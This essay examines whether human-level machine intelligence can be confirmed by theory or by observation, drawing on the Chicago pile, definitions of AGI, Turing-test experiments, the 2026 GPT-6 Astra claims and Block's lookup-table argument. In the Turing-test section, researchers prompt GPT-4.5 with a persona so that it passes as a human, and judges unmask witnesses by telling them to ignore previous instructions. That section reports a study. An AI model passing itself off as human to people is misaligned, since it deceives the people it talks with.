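# Confirming human-level machine intelligence by theory or by observation, and whether present machines differ from minds in degree or in kind

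## What it means to confirm human-level intelligence by theory or by observation

Human-level machine intelligence is the ability of a machine to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Researchers have pursued it since the field of artificial intelligence began in the 1950s. Around 2000, some who thought the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess began to call the original goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machine intelligence that covers a broad range of tasks. Many authors, though not all, now equate AGI with human-level intelligence. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left it to users to decide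 whether Astra met the definition.

People can try to support or refute a claim like Brockman's by theory or by observation. Theory-based confirmation means reasoning from an account of what intelligence is and how the machine works to the conclusion that the machine is human-level or that its design will become so. Observation-based confirmation means examining what the machine does in tests, conversation and work. Neither is an established term. In both, confirming a conclusion means giving strong grounds for it, which falls short of proof.

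### The nuclear chain reaction, reasoned out and then seen

Physicists reached the nuclear chain reaction first by theory and, nine years later, by observation. In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed talk of power from atoms as "moonshine", as Hargittai recounts in *Leo Szilard*. While waiting at a London traffic light, Szilard saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an atom of some element absorbed one neutron, split and released two, those two could split two more atoms and release four, and a large enough lump of the element would sustain the reaction. The reasoning was sound, but it depended on finding such an element. Szilard himself said "if we could find an element" in his recollection, in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, and admitted that he did not yet see how to look for one. He tried beryllium and indium,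 according to Atomic Archive's *Leo Szilard*, and neither worked.

Chemists in Berlin supplied the missing premise in 1938, when they found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that uranium atoms had split. By the spring of 1939 two teams at Columbia University had shown that splitting uranium gives off extra neutrons. Whether the reaction could sustain itself then depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the generation before. A starting stock of *N* neutrons becomes *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations, so the reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Impurities absorb some neutrons and others escape through the surface, and for a while nobody knew whether *k* could exceed 1 in practice. A bigger pile has a higher *k* because it has less surface for its volume and so loses a smaller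 share of its neutrons.

According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicists then built and measured thirty experimental piles too small to sustain a reaction. While the full-size pile of graphite and uranium was being built in a squash court in Chicago, Enrico Fermi used readings from it to predict, almost to the brick, where it would become self-sustaining. The team had every reason to expect success, "but still the demonstration had to be made". On 2 December 1942 George Weil drew out the last control rod in stages. At each stage but the last, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, once at a point that Fermi had marked on the graph beforehand. After the last stage, the count kept climbing. When *k* is slightly below 1 and stray neutrons enter the pile at a steady rate, the count levels off at 1/(1 − *k*) times that rate.

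Theory did very well here because a single measurable quantity, *k*, governed the outcome, and small piles gave its value before the big one existed. Before those measurements, even the best judges were guessing. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website *If Anyone Builds It*, reports that Fermi first answered the idea with "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a chance of 10 percent. It tells the story to argue that people can foresee a technology before anyone has built it. They can, but although Szilard's argument of 1933 and Fermi's prediction of 1942 both relied on theory, only Fermi's had measurements of *k* behind it. Intelligence has no agreed counterpart of *k*. The nearest candidate is the error that a language model makes in predicting text, which falls in a regular way as models grow, but people disagree about whether that error tracks intelligence.

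### Three claims that need different evidence

The same history keeps apart three claims about machines that writers on AI often run together:

- Some machine could be human-level. (Some element could sustain a chain reaction.)
- The present approach will reach human level if developers enlarge it. (This arrangement of uranium and graphite will run once it is big enough.)
- A present machine is human-level. (This pile is running.)

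A theoretical argument could show that human-level machine intelligence is possible, for instance by starting from the premise that the brain is a physical system whose workings a computer could reproduce. A single human-level machine would also show this. Failures by existing machines are only weak evidence against the possibility, just as Szilard's failures with beryllium and indium did not show that no element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

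The claim about enlargement is a forecast that relies on both observation and theory. It requires measurements of how performance changes with size, and a reason to expect the trend to continue beyond the sizes already built. Without that reason, the measurements don't rule out a change in the trend at larger sizes. Arguing that a machine is possible in principle isn't enough either, because it could still need a design that nobody has thought of.

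Brockman's claim is about a present machine, so observation has the obvious advantage that the machine can be tested. If someone knew enough about the procedures inside a model to work out how it would do on tasks nobody had set it, that would also count as confirmation, as Fermi's arithmetic did before the last rod came out. Rejecting Brockman's claim does not refute the other two, because showing that Astra falls short of human level does not show that a larger model would, still less that every possible machine would.

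### Transistors, neural networks and language models

These machines are neural networks that run on transistors. A transistor is an electronic switch where a voltage at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors make a logic gate, which outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on its inputs, and enough gates make a circuit that can add or multiply. A current AI chip has tens of billions of transistors or more.

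An artificial neural network is a very large formula that such chips evaluate. Its unit, the artificial neuron, takes in numbers *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This lets a layered network approximate a very wide range of functions. Without *f*, any number of layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum.

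Training sets the weights. The network begins with random ones and gives a poor answer to some example. A program measures the error, uses calculus to find which way each weight should move to shrink it, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this for a vast number of other examples. Engineers choose the layout of the formula, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody writes the weights by hand. The builders of a network therefore know every multiplication it performs but may still not know what procedure the arithmetic amounts to, which makes it harder to judge the machine from an account of how it works.

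A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, usually with billions of weights or more, that developers train to predict the next piece of text. Given the start of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the one that came next. To write, the system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so that it follows instructions and works through problems.

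The word "neural" can mislead. The artificial neuron is loosely modeled on the brain cell, which gathers signals through connections of varying strength and fires when they add up to enough. But living neurons fire in pulses, and a brain keeps altering its connections as it works, whereas an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training. The network is arithmetic that a chip's transistors carry out, and the same transistors work through millions of artificial neurons in turn, rather than each neuron having its own. A different kind of chip could run the same network with practically the same results. Comparing a transistor with a brain cell is therefore little help in comparing the network with a mind.

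### What counts as human level

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, attributes much of the disorder in this subject to AI projects copying different aspects of the mind. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) lists brain structure, outward behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, cognitive functions, and general principles such as rationality. Each of these except brain structure has a corresponding definition of human-level intelligence.

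Those who aim to reproduce human behaviour count a machine as human-level when nobody can tell it from a person, as in Turing's test, where the judge relies on conversation alone. A machine could fail this standard by being too quick or too knowledgeable.

Capability is the most common standard. Google DeepMind's version, which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) compares with its rivals', is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that definitions of AGI dropped the physical world as machines kept struggling to handle objects, until the term covered what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter instead limits AGI to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work",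 a definition that Franzen (2026) quotes alongside the Astra announcement in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Outperforming humans is a more demanding standard than matching them, and exam scores are only indirect evidence of success at paid work.

Any definition based on capability must also specify which humans the machine is compared with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one standard that requires a machine to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, and another that requires it to match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. A machine might meet the first standard long before the second, and either standard could reasonably be called "human-level".

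*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines human-level intelligence by cognitive functions. It uses ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and full marks represent the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. Those models are now old, but GPT-5's results show how uneven a machine's abilities can be. It received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

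The definition by principle gives little weight to skill itself. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle tests based on the work of the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. The organisation reasons that developers with unlimited training data can get a high score on almost any task, and the score then reflects the data. Wang makes a similar distinction. If *S*(*t*) is a system's problem-solving score at time *t*, Wang calls that score skill and finds intelligence closer to *S*′(*t*), the rate at which the score improves with experience. A single test measures *S* at one moment but not *S*′. To confirm human-level intelligence in this sense, an examiner has to watch the system learn and know what it had seen beforehand.

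Whether a machine counts as human-level can depend on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition by task performance. It did not hold under definitions by graded levels of capability, by a profile of abilities or by learning efficiency, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, and newer models might do better on every count, but the results suggest that two people could agree on everything a machine has done and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

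None of these definitions mentions consciousness, that is, whether there is anything it is like to be the system. People still confuse consciousness with intelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many who use the term AGI are really asking whether the machine has a soul or is conscious. Either trait might exist without the other. A machine might do all the cognitive work of a person and feel nothing, though its work would not show whether it felt anything, and an animal that fails every item on a reasoning test may well feel pain. The practical reason for considering intelligence separately is that researchers can measure task performance and learning curves but cannot yet measure experience in the same way.

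### Three meanings of "different in kind"

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler developed terms for comparing humans with other animals, and they also apply to machines. In *Intellect* (reissued in 2020), he says that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, like a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates do not. A difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference of degree produces it. Ice, water and steam, for example, behave differently but consist of the same molecules in more or less vigorous motion. A difference in kind is radical if no underlying difference of degree explains it.

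The claim that neural networks differ in kind from minds may mean that they lack a capacity, such as long-term memory storage, for which GPT-5 scored zero. Enlarging the network might never supply the missing capacity, but a new component or a new way of training might. On this reading, the present approach will not reach human level by growth alone, but some machine still could. The claim is also weaker than it sounds. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, remarked that by Adler's definition a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one.

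Adler's superficial difference, by contrast, arises when a quantity passes a threshold. In the Chicago pile, the reaction levelled off just below critical size and ran away once a few more bricks added a little uranium. If the gap between networks and minds is like that, it is really a difference of degree, since more of the same would close it. But an observer who had no theory of *k* and had seen only the thirty smaller piles fail could easily have concluded that a larger one would fail too.

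The strongest meaning is that a barrier prevents any computer, or any trained network, from having the capacity, whatever its size or design. If so, all three claims about machines are false. Adler suspected a similar barrier to conceptual thought. The argument was that concepts are universal and everything physical is particular, so conceptual thinking cannot be the act of a bodily organ such as the brain, and presumably not of a chip either. Observation could never establish such a barrier, because however many machines fail, a later one might succeed. But observation could disprove one, and Adler accepted this. Economos reports that a machine that conversed as plausibly as a person would have obliged Adler to re-examine his premises and find the mistake.

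## The case that behaviour already confirms it

Adler conceded that a machine able to converse like a person would have forced people to reconsider the supposed barrier between minds and machines. Several philosophers and AI researchers now argue that machines have gone well past that point, so their behaviour already confirms human-level intelligence. This reasoning goes back to a 1950 proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing.

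### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

Turing opened his paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" by asking whether machines can think. He thought the words too vague, and relying on their ordinary use would have meant settling the question by opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, both trying to pass as the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person. Typing hides looks and voice, which have no bearing on thought, but still allows questions on "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour".

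People judge one another's minds by what they say and do, and the argument behind Turing's imitation game is that they should judge machines the same way. If a machine's answers are as good as a person's, anyone who credits only the person with thought needs a further reason. A pass would therefore be strong evidence that the machine thinks. Failing would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because, as Turing acknowledged, a machine might think in a very unhuman way and lose for that reason.

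In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined question with "an operational definition" of intelligence. This slightly simplifies what Turing wrote. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out, in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that Turing asked about thinking and used the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

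Brockman was struck even more by a later passage on what Turing called a child machine. Turing doubted that programmers could write down all the rules for answering questions well, and suggested building a machine that learns from a teacher's rewards and punishments. LLM developers later took roughly this approach. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling person from machine after five minutes of questions.

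### GPT-4.5 in the imitation game

Machines took longer than that. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, first ran an easier version, in which a judge talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they found that judges took GPT-4 for human 54 percent of the time and real people for human 67 percent of the time. With a single witness, though, a judge can call everyone human. Turing's version prevents this by making the judge decide which of two witnesses is human. In earlier trials of that kind, judges had caught older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

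In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the two-witness version of the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Participants took turns as judge and human witness. The judge saw a split screen like a messaging app, with one conversation on each side, and had five minutes before deciding which witness was human. The analysis covered 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

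The researchers tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-405B from Meta. For comparison, they added GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. ELIZA was a check on the judges, because it would have won half its games if they had been guessing.

GPT-4.5 and Llama each played with two prompts. The bare prompt instructed the model to convince the judge that it was human, and included the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt added a character: a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, leaves off full stops, mostly answers in under five words and does not pretend to know much about the world. The researchers chose this prompt because it worked best of the five they tried in a pilot. A program also delayed every message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

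The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1, bare prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over the real person nearly three times in four, significantly more often than chance in both groups. They chose Llama with the persona about as often as the real person. When either model had only the bare prompt, judges correctly identified the person 62 to 64 percent of the time. That is within the 70 percent maximum Turing forecast, though he never offered that figure as a pass mark.

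The judges' methods limit what the result can confirm. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was a witness's writing style, and not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. A model that answered every question like an expert would probably have lost, and the persona worked partly by hiding what GPT-4.5 knew. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a test of humanlikeness, which measures intelligence only indirectly.

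The model deserves some of the credit for winning the experiment, along with whoever wrote its persona. The writer supplied a page of instructions, but the model had to apply them to whatever a stranger typed. Judges also took ELIZA for a human 23 percent of the time, which is weaker evidence that they were gullible than it looks. Many who chose ELIZA did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

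The short time limit, the lay judges and the lack of any reward for a correct verdict are more serious limitations. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either. Trained judges given an hour might do much better, although in this experiment people who knew more about LLMs or used chatbots more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-4.5 showed that a machine can pass for a person in a brief, casual chat, but confirming human-level intelligence by observation requires evidence from a much wider range of tasks.

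### From conversation to general competence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment invited by Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude from behaviour that current LLMs have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence". The four authors work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

They start from the usual standard, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and interpret it as requiring both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. A pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth, so it does not qualify. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one.

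Individual people are then the standard. Nobody has mastered every subject, few people ever make a scientific discovery, and everyone makes mistakes. If ordinary people are still generally intelligent, then general intelligence cannot require perfection, universal mastery or genius. On this view, it does not require a human-like design either, because the brain is only one possible architecture for intelligence. Much of the argument's force comes from the comparison with individual people, because many of the usual reasons for denying that a machine is human-level would disqualify most humans too.

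A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, commenting on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), objected that a machine has far more memory, data and energy than any human. Judging it by human results, the reader argued, is therefore like firing a shell from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection is a good one if intelligence means what a system achieves with given resources. It does not affect whether the machine can do the tasks, which is the criterion in Chen and colleagues' definition.

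Chen and colleagues next argue that we should judge whether machines are intelligent in the same way we judge other people. We infer another person's understanding "from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", without looking inside their head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates.

They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California:

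- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human has made.

The authors judge that the best LLMs had met the Turing-test and expert levels by early 2026. The conclusion does not depend on the superhuman level, though the mathematical proofs that AI systems found later that year are also relevant to that level.

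The argument gets from this record to its conclusion by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Chen and colleagues' hypothesis is that the machines have general intelligence. The best-known rival is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding any of it. If that were right, LLMs should fail on truly new problems. When LLMs solve such problems, defenders of the rival can predict that they will fail on some further problem instead, but each time they do, their hypothesis rules out less. Chen and colleagues call this "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

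The charge is fair if sceptics only ever weaken their hypothesis to fit new results. A sceptic can answer it by naming in advance a task that LLMs will fail and accepting the result. The inference also depends on which explanations are considered, and general intelligence and parroting are not the only two. A machine might, for example, understand a lot in areas that its training covered densely and very little elsewhere. Other critics challenged the basic step from behaviour to intelligence. They include Tim Maudlin, who used the old example of an enormous look-up table, and Gary Marcus and colleagues, who wrote in Nature's correspondence pages.

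The paper offers no theory of how LLMs came to be intelligent. Johnson quotes Leon Bergen, one of its co-authors, as saying, "We do not understand why we were successful". (He is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) The paper's case therefore rests almost entirely on observation. The lack of a theory is no objection in itself, since people recognised intelligence in one another long before anyone knew what neurons did.

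Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had reached a similar conclusion in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They argued that the LLMs of the time had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. People were reluctant to say so, they thought, because they doubted the metrics, were loyal to other theories of AI, believed in human exceptionalism, or worried about the economic consequences. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, sympathised with the thesis but thought that only the doubts about metrics were a good objection and that the rest were straw men. Explaining why people resist a conclusion also does little to support it. Chen and colleagues made a stronger case by addressing objections to the machines themselves.

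### Goals, bodies, learning and mistakes

Most of these objections name something that people have and LLMs seem to lack. Several philosophers who commented at Daily Nous found the replies to them too hasty.

One objection is that LLMs have no goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept this, and that even coding agents usually act only after a user gives them a task, but they hold that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when consulted and otherwise does nothing. They say autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Will Conner thought their position needed much more argument. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals when it meets a new situation, and pursue them adaptively. If so, LLMs are not generally intelligent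 and never could be.

On a weaker reading, Conner's condition about new goals requires a system to form subgoals within a task that someone else has set, as a coding agent does when it runs into an unexpected bug and fixes that first. On a stronger reading, the system must act without being asked. LLMs fail that, but a short program could supply the missing trigger by prompting the model every hour to look around and choose something worth doing. People could then test whether the model chose well and kept at it for months. The objection therefore does not show that LLMs are barred from general intelligence in principle, but it does show that the Oracle comparison leaves out deciding what to do next, which is a large part of human cognitive work.

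The authors have more trouble with the objection that intelligence requires a body. They point out that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and was no less intelligent for it. They see an anthropocentric bias in requiring a body only of machines. Daniel Story noticed that this is in tension with their own definition of general intelligence, which is itself anthropocentric. If controlling a body is among the cognitive tasks that humans do, the alien may be highly intelligent and still lack general intelligence as the authors define it. They could answer that motor control is not cognitive, or that the words "almost all" in their definition leave room to omit it. Either answer is defensible, but would limit their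 conclusion to roughly what a person can do at a desk. Mitchell found that definitions of AGI had already drifted towards that narrower range.

Conner added that serious arguments for embodiment are about feedback. On this view, general intelligence requires a system to receive responses from its environment and adapt to them, and a human body is just one way to do so. Hawking is a poor counterexample because he always had a body and grew up using it. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of most movement, but not whether it could develop without any. LLMs are better evidence on that point because they developed from text. Chen and colleagues note that they can still help researchers decide which experiment to run next in biology or materials science. Text evidently carries a lot of knowledge about the physical world, though proposing an experiment is less demanding than performing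 one.

One objection is that a child can learn a concept from a few examples, while an LLM needs a vast amount of data. Chen and colleagues reply that billions of years of evolution gave children a head start, a kind of "pre-training" that built useful expectations into the brain. They add that slow learning does not make the finished skill worse, since a chess master who needed ten years may play as well as one who needed one. Elisa Freschi thought the disparity far too large for such a reply. Freschi argued that babies learn to talk from so little speech that the easiest explanation is that they recognise a pattern, whereas LLMs rely on sheer quantity of data. David Duffy answered that learning from less data need not mean learning by an incommensurable process.

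The chess example works only if intelligence is the same as skill. Wang and ARC Prize equate it with learning, so by their definition the player who needed one year is more intelligent. The appeal to evolution is stronger, but it cannot explain everything that children learn quickly, because they do not inherit the vocabulary of their language. Both sides also compare a child with a network in its initial training, which is weak evidence of how efficiently a trained model learns something unfamiliar.

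LLMs also state falsehoods with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Chen and colleagues reply that newer models do it less, and that humans also confidently assert things based on false memories, biases and perceptual illusions. Freschi objects that this reply relies on a misleading word. An LLM that "hallucinates" has picked the wrong statistical correlate, and its mistakes can be quite unlike a person's. Another commenter says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their own knowledge is weak, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable.

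Strange mistakes don't prove that a machine lacks intelligence, since an intelligent alien would presumably make them too, but they do make judging a machine less like judging a person. Chen and colleagues say that we credit a person with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for LLMs. We can do this because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a story or notice that a question makes no sense. If a machine's strengths and failures follow a different pattern, its tested abilities are weaker evidence of its untested ones, so we need more evidence to reach the same conclusion.

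### The declarations of September 2026

Chen and colleagues at least stated a definition and said what evidence met it, which the industry leaders who declared the arrival of AGI seven months later did not do. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that, at the briefing for GPT-6 Astra, Brockman thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to this model. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and pointed out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer depended on it. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called the term irrelevant.

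Within days Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors and had another 400,000 coming. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence rather than his word, though it doesn't make the claim false.

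The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) a week after the launch. It found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so the society compared Astra's results with many proposed tests, from Turing's game to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Astra had done very well on some tests, including ARC Prize's interactive puzzles, but nobody had tried it directly on others. The society also cautioned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and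 checked it.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He named none in advance, so his prediction is open to the complaint that Chen and colleagues made about sceptics. Brockman's and Huang's statements have a similar fault, because neither man said what result would have shown that Astra was not AGI. They may still be right, and anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' definition and agrees that the models of early 2026 met it has good reason to think that Astra does too.

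## The case that behaviour alone cannot confirm it

Some critics of Chen and colleagues object to inferring intelligence from behaviour, however high machines score. They argue that the same behaviour can come from intelligence or from something else, so an observer also needs to know how the machine produces it. Their best-known example is an imaginary machine that converses perfectly without intelligence.

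### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a large team listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. The team might give the replies a definite personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge answers with C, and the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. Because the list covers anything the judge might type, the machine always has a reply.

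Such a machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". It only looks up replies in a table, so if it makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun and wrote it down. Block accepted that a machine's intelligence could be its own if engineers one day gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, just as people's intelligence is their own although their parents helped to produce it. The lookup machine is a counterexample to the view that being intelligent simply is being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

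Nobody could build the table. Take a conversation of only 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each of the 100 places can hold any of 10,000 words, so the number of possible conversations is

10,000¹⁰⁰ = (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

Storing one reply for each string would take 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The team could leave out the gibberish, which makes up most of the strings, but covering an hour of conversation would add more entries than this removes. Block considered an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and calculated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for a conversation of 100 sentences.

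The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who raised the table as an objection to Chen and colleagues in the discussion at Daily Nous, accepts that it is impossible in practice but says this does not matter because the example is conceptual. He argues that if something with no intelligence could meet Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, the definition is wrong, whether or not anyone could build it. Block gave much the same answer, and added that the table might be physically possible in a universe where matter was infinitely divisible.

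They are right about the definition if "intelligence" means the possession of thought or reason, as it does for Block. Someone who uses "human-level" only for what a machine can do may readily accept that the table would qualify. But the example is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as evidence. Anyone can imagine smoke without fire, yet smoke is still a good reason to believe that something is burning. The size of the table also matters a great deal for evidence, because a judge who has had an hour of sensible conversation with a machine can be sure that no table of all possible conversations produced it. Even a network with a trillion weights is too small to store a reply to every possible exchange, so it must produce many of its replies in some other way.

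The philosopher Daniel Dennett favoured defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answered that this gives up the original view, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. It does, but an observer can partly check that condition from the machine's size and speed, without knowing what procedure it follows. Block also offered a counterexample, a computer that works out the path of every particle in your body and so replies exactly as you would. Block thought that this machine would not be intelligent either, but admitted that the argument for this was incomplete. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the lack of intelligence of the table in Block's original example lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its inner process.

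### How a machine's origin changes what its behaviour shows

Another of Maudlin's arguments does not need an impossible machine. We attribute intelligence to others by inference to the best explanation, and such an inference should take into account everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. Maudlin compares this with shopping for fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store grew on a plant. But if you learned that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that the store might stock it, a quick look would no longer be enough, even though the fruit looked the same.

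Maudlin thinks an LLM's origin matters in the same way. A large team of engineers built it, and it never grew up or went to school. Even when we judge a person's intelligence, we want to know whether they had a phone to cheat with. Maudlin would sooner credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than an LLM, since the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did.

Knowing how behaviour is produced can completely change what we conclude from it, as in a chess story that Block tells. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back on the first, and continues this way. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so Jones is certain to score one point out of two, by a win and a loss or by two draws. Someone who saw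 only the moves would think Jones a very strong player, but someone who knew the method would learn nothing from the moves about how well Jones plays.

Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, makes the argument exact. In terms of odds,

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of the same result if it is false. Suppose that a person and a machine each pass the same law exam, and that the hypothesis is that the candidate can reason about law in general. All the numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

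| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before the exam | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Chance of passing if the candidate can reason about law | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of passing if the candidate cannot | 2% | 40% |
| Likelihood ratio | 40 | 2 |
| Odds after the exam | 40 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Probability after the exam | 98% | 67% |

The machine is more likely than the person to pass without being able to reason, because its training text may have included thousands of similar questions with answers, far more than any person could memorise. A pass therefore makes it nearly certain that the person can reason, but leaves a one-in-three chance that the machine cannot. Someone who reaches different conclusions about the two need not be prejudiced against machines.

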